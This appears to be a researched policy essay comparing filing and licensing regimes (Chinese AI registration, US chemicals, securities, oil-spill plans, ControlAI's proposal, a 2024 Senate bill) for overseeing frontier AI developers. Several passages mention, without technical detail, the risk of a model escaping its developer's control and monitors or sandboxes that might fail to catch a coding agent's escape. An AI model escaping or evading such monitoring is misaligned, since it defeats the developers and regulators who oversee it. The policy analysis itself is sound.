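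The licence doesn't seem very hard to get, at least for Chinese companies. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed the local registration, according to the CAC figures in ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 services and 435 apps at the end of 2025. The number of new services also rose from 48 in January and February to 133 in September and October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

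Beijing's internet office said in February that it had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by advising applicants one to one, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That average includes only successful filings, so it doesn't show how many companies the office turned away or how many gave up.

Some Chinese legal scholars think a filing procedure shouldn't work like this. Wang Youhai, in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* (2023), argued that a filing is meant to give regulators information and doesn't forbid the activity. He listed "filing-style licensing" among the abuses he found in practice. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025) argues that the offices' duty in algorithm filings should be to receive the material, review the procedure and tell providers clearly what to correct. Under either proposal, the government could still require approval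 for chatbots, but it would have to do so openly, in a law that states the grounds for refusal.

### New chemicals in the United States

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical. The EPA could extend the period to 180 days, and could restrict or block the chemical if it found enough reason for concern. If it did nothing, the company could go ahead. Congress later changed what happens when the EPA doesn't act, which turned the notice requirement into something very close to a licence.

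The act didn't require companies to test a chemical before sending the notice. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported the EPA's estimate that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. The agency mostly had to predict a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals. A company that had never tested its chemical could therefore get through review more easily than one that had tested it and found a problem. An AI registry that records only the tests a developer chose to run could discourage testing in the same way.

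In 2016 Congress amended the act to require the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before anyone may manufacture it. If the agency finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start. If it finds that the chemical does or may present such a risk, or that it has too little information to tell, it must impose restrictions, which can include a ban or a requirement to do more tests. The review period is still 90 days, but if the EPA misses the deadline, the company gets its fee back and has to keep waiting.

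The EPA usually misses its 90-day deadline for reviewing new chemicals. GAO found that the agency typically met it less than 10% of the time for reviews completed from 2017 through 2022. An industry count in Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* found that the agency met the deadline for 28 of 399 chemicals, or 7%. If silence had still counted as consent after 90 days, companies could have started making many of these chemicals before the agency had finished reviewing them. But the delay also holds back harmless chemicals, including some that might replace more dangerous ones already on sale.

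The EPA blamed its chemical review delays on a shortage of staff and money. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reports that GAO sided with the manufacturers in its January 2025 report, attributing the delays to the lack of a standardised review process. Both explanations are plausible and relevant to AI. A new AI office would have few specialists, and nobody yet has a standard procedure for judging whether a frontier model is safe.

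A licensing office also comes under pressure to approve applications. The advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, which represents whistleblowers at the EPA, told Chemical Processing that managers and senior staff were altering risk assessments to get chemicals onto the market. That is an allegation by one side in a long dispute, but officials do have an incentive to approve. A company that can't sell its product until an official decides will complain to the official's superiors about every delay, while people who might fall ill in twenty years don't know they should complain.

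The change's effect on safety is much harder to measure. The EPA has said that under the old law it made formal findings on only about a fifth of the chemicals submitted to it, and that it must now make them for all. The extra scrutiny has probably prevented some harm, but there appears to be no good estimate of the injuries or illnesses avoided. Making one would be difficult because a chemical's effects can take decades to appear, and nobody can observe what a blocked chemical would have done.

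### Selling shares to the public

US companies selling shares have had to deal with two kinds of regulatory review, one of disclosure and one of merit. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and can't sell the shares until the statement takes effect. The SEC's staff check whether the company has told investors what they need to know, such as how much it owes and who is suing it. They don't judge whether the shares are a good investment, and it is illegal to tell a buyer that they have.

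By law, the statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing, unless the SEC steps in. Companies nearly always give up this right by adding a standard paragraph that delays the effective date until SEC staff are satisfied. One reason is that amending the statement, for instance to add the final share price, normally restarts the 20 days. Companies and their bankers also don't want to sell shares when the SEC might later find the statement misleading and issue a stop order.

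So the federal system is a filing in law but close to a licence in practice, at least for disclosure. The automatic date still lets companies proceed if the office stops working. When a government shutdown sent most of the SEC's reviewers home in October 2025, several companies, including the business travel company Navan, relied on the automatic date to go public.

Some states went further and practised merit review, in which officials could stop a company from selling shares to residents if the terms seemed unfair or the investment too risky, even if the company had described it honestly. In December 1980, Apple offered shares to the public at $22 each. Federal law allowed the sale once Apple had made the required disclosures, but Massachusetts barred it as too risky because the price was very high compared with Apple's earnings.

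This looks like a terrible mistake today, because later splits turned each of those shares into 224, at an original cost of about ten cents each. It looked more sensible in the summer of 1982, when the shares had fallen to about half the offering price. Apple is also a very unrepresentative example. People still talk about it because it became so valuable, and have forgotten the offerings that merit regulators blocked and that later failed.

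The studies of merit review are mostly old and don't settle whether it helped investors. Several from the 1970s and 1980s compared the later returns of offerings that passed a state's review with those of offerings that didn't, and reached conflicting results. Such comparisons also miss any fraudsters whom the review discouraged from applying. In 2013 the economist Ashwini Agrawal used a better method, comparing companies as states adopted their first securities laws at different times in the 1910s and 1920s. He found that companies subject to the new laws paid higher dividends, issued more shares, grew more and performed better. But these laws combined merit review with other protections, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

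In 1996 Congress exempted shares listed on the main national exchanges from state merit review, so an offering like Apple's would no longer need approval from Massachusetts.

We know what Massachusetts investors missed only because other states allowed the sale and Apple's shares had a public price. If a national AI office refused to license a model, nobody would find out what the model would have done. The office would learn when it had approved a dangerous model, but usually not when it had blocked a useful one, so it would probably become too cautious over time. The pressure from applicants that the EPA's critics describe would make it less cautious, and it's hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

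### Proposals for prior approval

Some campaigners would rather have a licence that is called a licence. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, would turn national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence:

- a training licence, for any developer planning a run above 10^25 operations, who would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut the system down;
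- a compute licence, for cloud companies and data centres with a capacity above 10^17 operations per second, which would have to track their hardware and identify their customers;
- an application licence, for developers building on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the application doesn't significantly increase the model's capabilities.

The regulator could also ban certain capabilities, even in models below the thresholds. If a developer broke these bans, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its systems and seek criminal charges.

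ControlAI's main reason for a training licence is that leading scientists and the chief executives of some AI companies have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the companies' safety commitments are voluntary. If that danger is real, it makes little sense to let a run begin and hope to stop it later. The licence would also close the gap in the FRONTIER Act that lets a new developer finish its first frontier run before it has to publish a safety framework.

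Several objections to this scheme are fairly strong. The compute threshold is extremely low. One Nvidia H100, a chip that many laboratories bought in 2023 and 2024, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a data centre with a little over 100 of them would need a licence. At full theoretical speed, a data centre right at the threshold would need

10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds,

or more than three years, to complete a single run that requires a training licence. ControlAI presumably wants to stop developers from spreading one run over many small sites, but the regulator would have to license a great many universities and ordinary companies to prevent it. A threshold a hundred times higher would still cover any site that could finish such a run in under twelve days.

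The bans are also broad. Under one, AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems. Taken literally, this would cover a coding assistant that fixes a bug in a training script. Another prohibits systems that surpass human intelligence "in general tasks", and the regulator would need a way to measure that before it could enforce the ban fairly.

A more basic difficulty with the training licence is that the model doesn't exist when the developer applies, so officials would have to judge the plan for it. They could reasonably ask about the developer's security, its tests during training and when it would stop the run. British offshore regulators judge plans too, but they know far more about how platforms fail than anyone knows about how a much larger model will behave. Reviewing the licence at several points during the run would deal with this better than making a single decision at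 the start.

*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) objects to licences for generative AI more generally, arguing that a standard for approval before launch is even more rigid than a ban on particular outputs. The licences it opposes would require a developer to prove that its system is fair and accurate, which would be difficult for any chatbot developer. The objection is weaker against a licence that covers only catastrophes, since the developer has much less to prove.

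Delay would matter too. The developer in the earlier example settled its plan on February 10 and wanted to start training on March 1. If it applied for a licence on February 10 and approval took two months, the average in Beijing, it would start around April 10, and its reserved computers would sit idle or do other work for forty days. A developer that knew the rule would apply earlier, and a wait of a few weeks is worth accepting to prevent a disaster. A wait as long as Apple's in China would be much harder to defend. A licensing office for the largest runs would receive far fewer applications than the EPA does, so it could avoid the worst delays if it had enough qualified staff.

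#### The 2024 Senate bill

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, proposed something fairly close to a licence for releasing frontier models. Its findings cite Senate subcommittee testimony that the government might lack the authority to deal with extreme risks from such models. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Its rules would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

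Before deploying a model, the developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results with a written notice. The evaluation would have measured whether the model made it easier to create biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats than it would be without access to a frontier model. The under secretary in charge of the office could then have started a review, demanded more material, and prohibited deployment if the developer hadn't reduced these risks enough. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

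But the bill didn't require the developer to have a licence, or expressly require it to wait. The under secretary was allowed but not required to review a model, and the ban applied only to models she had already prohibited. A developer could apparently have released a model the day after giving notice. If it had published the weights, a prohibition 60 days later would have been useless, because anyone could have copied them by then. The bill allowed the Secretary of Commerce to set timelines for these steps by regulation, which could have closed this gap. Requiring 90 days' notice would have made the system work much like the chemicals law of 1976.

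Such a rule could easily have become a licence in practice. The under secretary would have had 90 days to complete a review, starting when she accepted the notice, but the bill set no deadline or conditions for acceptance. If developers had to wait until the review period ended, she could have kept a model off the market indefinitely by never accepting the notice. For a developer that fixed its model and asked for another review, the 90 days would have started when she received the request, and the same wording would have avoided the problem for the first notice.

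The drafters took some of the usual objections seriously. They limited the evaluation to the listed weapons and cyber risks, which would have kept the office from expanding it into a general test of whether a chatbot behaves well. That limit also excluded the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, unless it showed up as one of the listed threats. They stated that new requirements shouldn't keep new companies out of the market. They authorised $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside civil service pay rules, which would have helped it avoid the EPA's staffing problems.

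The Senate bill's prohibition would have covered only the release of a model outside the developer's custody. A laboratory could have used a model it knew to be dangerous on its own network indefinitely, even while the office was deciding whether to allow its release. ControlAI's training licence would apply much earlier, but officials would have to make their most important decision when they had the least evidence. The Senate bill expired with that Congress on January 3, 2025, about two weeks after its introduction.

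## What is gained and lost by leaving the office no discretion?

The 2024 Senate bill would have let the under secretary choose which models to review and perhaps how long each developer waited. A legislature can avoid giving anyone that much power by making the duty ministerial, which means the office must accept every complete filing. Developers then get equal treatment, and a court can intervene if the office turns a developer away. But the office must also accept complete filings that are wrong or absurd. US courts have dealt with both sides of this trade-off, mostly in cases about land, oil, medicines and newspapers.

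### Favouritism and speed

Until 1838, anyone opening a bank in New York generally needed a charter, which the state legislature granted by special law. Politicians steered these charters to their allies, and some took bribes. The Free Banking Act of 1838 let people open a bank by filing a certificate and depositing bonds or mortgages with the state comptroller to back the paper money the bank issued. The comptroller only had to check the deposit, so it no longer mattered which party a banker supported.

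Michigan had tried much the same thing a year earlier, with weaker safeguards. Dozens of banks opened, and nearly all soon failed. Some had shown inspectors boxes of nails hidden under a layer of silver coins.

New York's version worked better, though some of its banks also failed when their bonds lost value. One important difference was that the state held the bonds itself, whereas Michigan's bankers kept their own coins. A ministerial check works well if the law requires something a clerk can verify, and badly if it requires only a claim. A clerk can verify an AI developer's address more easily than its statement that its monitoring works.

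DIGIT is part of a department that descends partly from the office New York created in 1851 to supervise those banks. DIGIT has no stated ground for refusing a registration, so a governor who dislikes a company can't easily use the register against it. Developers have good reason to value this protection, since a trade dispute may have prolonged Apple's wait in China.

A ministerial duty is usually quick to perform, but not if the conditions are technical. The US Clean Water Act requires officials to "promptly review" an offshore operator's oil spill response plan and to approve it if it meets six requirements. Shell updated its plans for two Arctic seas in May 2011 and again in early 2012. Officials approved them in February and March 2012, according to *Alaska Wilderness League v. Jewell* (2015), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Environmental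 groups then sued, and the case was still before the court at the end of 2015. DIGIT can check an address in minutes, but a fixed list of requirements for a safety case could take as long to apply as the one for spill plans.

### Can anyone make the office act?

US judges are reluctant to tell officials how to use their discretion, and the Supreme Court decided *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) on that basis. An environmental group had complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage parts of Utah that the bureau had a duty to manage "so as not to impair" their suitability as wilderness. The justices unanimously rejected the claim because the law set the aim but left the bureau to decide how to achieve it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most lawsuits against federal agencies, a court can compel an agency only to take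 a discrete action that the law requires.

The Supreme Court gave the example of a law that told the Federal Communications Commission to issue rules within six months. A court could have ordered the commission to issue the rules, but couldn't have decided their content. The same would apply to the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks. If the Under Secretary missed her 180-day deadline, a court could order her to issue requirements. She could then issue weak ones, and anyone who objected would have to bring a separate case arguing that they were arbitrary.

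A decision not to enforce the law is even harder to challenge. *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) began when prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it hadn't approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review such refusals, because an agency has to consider whether it would win and whether its staff would do more good elsewhere, and judges are poorly placed to second-guess it. In a separate opinion, Justice Brennan wrote that courts could still review a refusal obtained with a bribe.

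The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* explains that legislators can overcome this presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow. For example, one law required the Secretary of Labor to investigate complaints about union elections, and to sue if he found probable cause to believe a violation had occurred. When the Secretary declined to sue, a union member could ask a court to review the decision. The FRONTIER Act sets no such condition for its emergency orders. If a Secretary of Commerce ignored the report about the power-station model, probably nobody could get a court to order action.

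Someone also has to be entitled to sue. Federal courts hear suits only from people with a concrete injury, and *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has severely limited who can challenge government inaction. A developer has an obvious injury if the office turns away its registration, but a resident who suspects that nobody read an alarming incident report usually has no concrete injury.

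These are federal rules, so they don't govern DIGIT or California's incident desk. Under Article 78, New York's own procedure for suing officials, judges similarly order officials to perform ministerial acts but not to reach a particular judgement. A legislature that wants officials to read every report shouldn't rely on lawsuits. It could require the office to publish how many reports it received and how many it reviewed, or let the state's auditors check.

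### Free speech and licences

American free-speech law is another reason to limit an office's discretion. In City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co. (1988), a newspaper challenged an Ohio city's rules on placing newspaper vending boxes on public property. The mayor could grant or refuse the yearly permits. He had to state his reasons for a refusal, but nothing limited what those reasons could be. The Supreme Court struck down this discretion by four votes to three, because newspapers might soften their criticism of the mayor to keep their permits, and a court would find it hard to tell whether he had refused one because of an editorial. The newspaper could sue without first applying for a permit.

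Courts have not settled whether this rule covers AI models. The best precedent for developers comes from the 1990s, when researchers needed an export licence to publish encryption software online. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on speech, partly because officials had no clear criteria. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does.

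Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers read source code to learn from it but nobody reads a trillion numbers. A developer might instead argue that a model's answers are speech, and that a licence to deploy the model is therefore a licence to speak. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, though other judges may disagree.

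The majority in Lakewood also distinguished laws aimed at expression from general ones such as building regulations. A newspaper needs a building permit for its printing plant, but that permit is rarely useful for censorship. A licence for training runs looks fairly similar to a building permit if officials consider only the laboratory's security and the model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. A licence that depends on whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers about politics, as in China, would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

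The rule against unlimited licensing power doesn't require an office with no discretion. A court would probably be more willing to accept a law that lists technical grounds for refusal and sets a short deadline than one that lets an official block any model that seems contrary to the public interest. New York's registration rule should be safe from this objection, since DIGIT can't use it to judge a model.

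### Can the law make a developer write the document?

Removing an official's discretion doesn't answer the objection that the government may be forcing a company to speak. California passed a law requiring large social media companies to report to its attorney general, who would publish the reports, on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on politically contested subjects. The state later agreed not to enforce that part.

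A month earlier, in a case brought by the trade group NetChoice, the same court had upheld an order blocking another California requirement, that online services assess how their features might harm children. This ruling is probably the closer precedent for a safety case, because the law would have made companies give an opinion on how dangerous their own products were. NetChoice has also criticised the June 2026 draft of the federal AI bill, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that its complaint there was about trade secrets and private records.

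The state would have a stronger defence for most AI filings. Courts are usually lenient about rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as an address, the date of an incident or the number of operations in a training run. They may also be more lenient if only officials see the filing. In 2011 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a rule that required an investment manager to report its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and stressed that the commission was the only audience.

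Safety cases are more open to a compelled-speech challenge because they contain opinions, and published frameworks are more open to one than confidential incident reports. A state could reply that the escape of a dangerous model isn't a political controversy in the way that hate speech is, and that preventing mass deaths justifies some compelled speech. That argument seems fairly good, but a legislature could reduce the legal risk by asking for test results and methods and letting officials draw the conclusions. This would give the office more work and more discretion, so the safest rule on compelled speech can conflict with the goal of limiting officials' discretion.

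The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules doesn't depend on the bill's own filing duties. If a court struck down some of those duties as compelled speech, the ban might survive, and developers would then not have to make those filings to anyone. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that makes the ban depend on the duties.

### The walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

In 2009 the US government approved BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the region's sensitive wildlife, though none of them live there. Someone had apparently copied the list from an Arctic plan. BP's plan also listed a wildlife expert, a professor who had died four years earlier. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf. Eleven people died, and oil leaked into the sea for 87 days.

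The mention of walruses in BP's plan was harmless in itself, but it showed that nobody had read the plan carefully. More important claims in the plan were also unreliable. BP said it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. By official estimates, the well released at most about 62,000 barrels a day, yet skimming vessels collected only about 3% of all the oil released.

This office wasn't purely ministerial, because its officials could require BP to amend a plan that didn't meet the legal requirements. The case is therefore mainly evidence of careless review. But if the office had only checked for completeness, officials would have had to accept the plan even if they had noticed the walruses in it. The AI equivalent might be a safety case that describes a sandbox the developer stopped using a year ago.

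Shell's Arctic plans led to a similar dispute about capacity. The environmental groups thought Shell was assuming it could recover 90% to 95% of any spilled oil, and a federal science agency had raised the same worry. The office replied that Shell was claiming only to have enough storage for that much oil, and the Ninth Circuit accepted this explanation. The distinction is reasonable, but a hurried reader could easily miss it. A developer might likewise report that its monitor can read every action a coding agent takes, and a hurried official might conclude that the monitor catches every escape.

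#### What else disappears with discretion

The main issue in the Shell case was whether officials had any choice about approving the plans. US agencies must consult wildlife specialists before taking a discretionary action that may affect endangered species. They must also study the environmental effects of major federal actions, but not of actions they have no power to refuse. The court held, by two votes to one, that officials had to approve any plan that met the six requirements, so they did not need to consult the specialists or carry out a separate environmental study.

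The practical loss was smaller than it sounds, because officials had considered the spill plans when they studied the environmental effects of Shell's drilling plans. Judge Dorothy Nelson replied in dissent that those earlier studies hadn't considered any alternatives to Shell's methods for dealing with a spill.

Nelson also denied that the six requirements were a checklist. One requires the operator to have the equipment to clean up a worst-case spill "to the maximum extent practicable". It is hard to see how an official could decide whether a plan meets that standard without using judgement. She seems to have the better argument, since the word "shall" doesn't make a vague condition precise.

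The office itself had argued that it had no discretion. When the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, several dissenting judges warned that the ruling would encourage agencies to shed their duties by claiming to have no discretion. An AI office short of staff would be tempted to do the same, and could interpret a duty to "review" incident reports as a duty only to open each file.

The majority had relied on the Chevron doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a federal AI office would find it harder to define its own duties so narrowly. Legislators would still do better to specify what a review must include.

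### When people read "filed" as "approved"

An office can cause harm by accepting a document if people take acceptance as endorsement. For example, many medical device makers only have to register with the FDA and list their products, and some have advertised this as a sign of quality. Federal rules treat any suggestion that registration means official approval as misbranding. The FDA doesn't issue registration certificates, and it has had to warn firms that produce official-looking ones.

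New York's public list of AI developers could create the same confusion. A developer might truthfully describe itself as "registered with the New York State Department of Financial Services", and a hospital choosing a chatbot might be impressed by this and skip its own checks. The risk grows if customers routinely ask for proof of registration, as Hadfield and colleagues hoped they would, because this makes registration look more meaningful than it is.

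The objection that people will mistake a filing for an approval is strongest for safety cases. Few people would think a state had tested a model because it had recorded the developer's address, but "safety case accepted" sounds as if the office has judged the model safe. A legislature could copy the FDA's rule and forbid developers from presenting a filing as an approval. It could also require the office to mark each public entry "received, not reviewed" where that is true. This would cost almost nothing, although some readers will always miss the label.

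### Suing over a broken duty

A fixed duty also exposes the government to lawsuits if its staff break it. In May 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz took a dose of oral polio vaccine and caught polio from it, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family sued the federal government for licensing the vaccine and releasing the batch. People can sue the US government for negligence in many situations, but not over an official's use of a "discretionary function".

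The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the manufacturer had to submit. Under the regulations, an application didn't even count as filed until the data arrived. In the Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the justices unanimously held that the discretionary exception didn't bar this claim, because officials had no discretion to issue a licence without the data. (The justices had to assume that the allegations were true at this stage, so they didn't decide whether officials had actually broken the rule.)

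The family's other complaint about the licence was that the vaccine didn't meet safety standards. They could sue over that too if officials had never checked, or had known that it failed. If officials had checked and wrongly concluded that it passed, the family could sue only if the check involved applying scientific standards without any policy judgement. The Supreme Court left the trial court to decide whether it did.

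It contrasted the family's case with Varig Airlines, an earlier ruling about air accidents. The aviation regulator had certified aircraft without inspecting them fully because it had decided to rely on spot checks. Victims couldn't sue over that decision or over how staff carried out the checks, since both involved choices about how to use limited resources.

Suppose Congress required the Under Secretary to obtain the logs of a developer's escape tests before accepting a safety case, and her staff accepted one without them. If the model later escaped and injured someone, the victim could use Berkovitz to get past the discretionary function exception. The victim would still have to prove that the missing logs made a difference, and that a private person who did the same would be liable under state law. If the Under Secretary were merely allowed to ask for the logs, the exception would probably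 bar the case at the start.

This threat gives officials a good reason to follow fixed rules, but it also gives an agency a reason to lobby for vague ones. The threat would be weaker in New York, where courts don't allow negligence claims over discretionary acts and allow them over ministerial acts only if the government owed the victim a special duty. A person injured by an AI model would find it hard to show that DIGIT owed them more than it owed everyone else.

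### Designs between a clerk and a judge

Legislators can combine fixed duties with limited judgement in several ways. They can list the permitted grounds for refusal, as the law on security interests does, so that officials can't invent their own. The grounds can cover more than missing pages without requiring officials to judge whether a model is safe. For example, the office could return a safety case if the test results come from a different version of the model, if two figures contradict each other, or if the document describes safeguards that don't exist. Officials applying a similar ground would have caught the walruses, but not the developer's doubtful assumption that its sandbox and monitor fail independently.

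If legislators want a checklist, they should keep words such as "adequate" and "reasonable" out of it. The federal government must let a state take over certain water-pollution permits if the state meets nine criteria, most of which concern the state's legal powers. When Arizona applied, everyone agreed that it met all nine. But judges disagreed about Shell's plans, largely because one of the six requirements contained the phrase "maximum extent practicable".

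If a filing stood automatically after a deadline, officials could not block a developer by doing nothing. The Supreme Court required something similar for film censorship in 1965, when it held that a censor must either license a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The danger is that filings would stand because the office was busy, which could happen regularly, given how often the EPA misses its deadline for new chemicals. For the most dangerous models, a missed deadline could instead send the filing to a more senior official, who would have a few days to decide.

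It is harder for an office to ignore an alarming filing if it must read each one and write down its reasons. In Heckler, Justice Marshall agreed that the FDA could refuse to act, but he objected to the presumption against judicial review. He pointed out that the agency had explained its refusal in writing, so a court could judge whether it was reasonable. In the coding-agent example, an official who had to explain in two paragraphs why 3,000 clean tests were enough for a million tasks would probably notice the problem while writing.

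Written reasons take time and expertise, though. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal workers to enforce it, the June draft was "just words on paper". An office with very few specialists might write the same paragraph for every filing.

Random checks make better use of a small staff. Suppose eight developers each file a quarterly summary of internal risks, and the office draws two of the eight by lot every quarter for a thorough review. A developer has a one-in-four chance of selection each time. If it files misleading summaries all year, the chance that the office examines at least one of them is

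1 − (3/4)^4 ≈ 0.68.

So the office could do a quarter of the work and still have about a two-in-three chance of examining a persistent offender, but a developer that misled it only once would have a three-in-four chance of avoiding a thorough review. Officials could improve these odds by also reviewing filings that look risky, such as the first one about a much more capable model. That would bring back some discretion, which they could use to harass an unpopular company, so they should record why they chose each extra filing. If a federal office worked this way, Varig suggests that victims usually couldn't sue it over the filings it didn't examine.

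Finally, the legislature could give the substantive judgement to a separate body, as Hadfield recommended in Canada. A developer could then stay on the register even if that body rejected its argument about its sandbox, and the registrar would have no approvals to trade for favours. But dividing the work can leave some questions unexamined, as Judge Nelson thought had happened with Shell's plans, when one office checked the six requirements and an earlier study covered the wider effects. The law would need to specify which body must consider each question and require the registrar to report anything alarming to the other body.

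The balance of these costs depends on what the developer is filing.

| Filing | Cost of too little discretion | Cost of too much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The register may list false owners or a contact who never answers | Officials can hold up an unpopular company over trivial details |
| Training run | Officials can't question an implausible estimate or ask about a change of plan | The notice can turn into an unofficial licence, and reserved computers sit idle |
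| Incident | A serious report may get no follow-up, and a victim's report may go unread | Officials can bury reports that embarrass an ally, and developers who fear unpredictable treatment report less |
| Safety case | The office must accept a complete but worthless argument, which the public may take for an approved one | Officials can block useful models or approve dangerous ones, and courts will find it hard to correct them |
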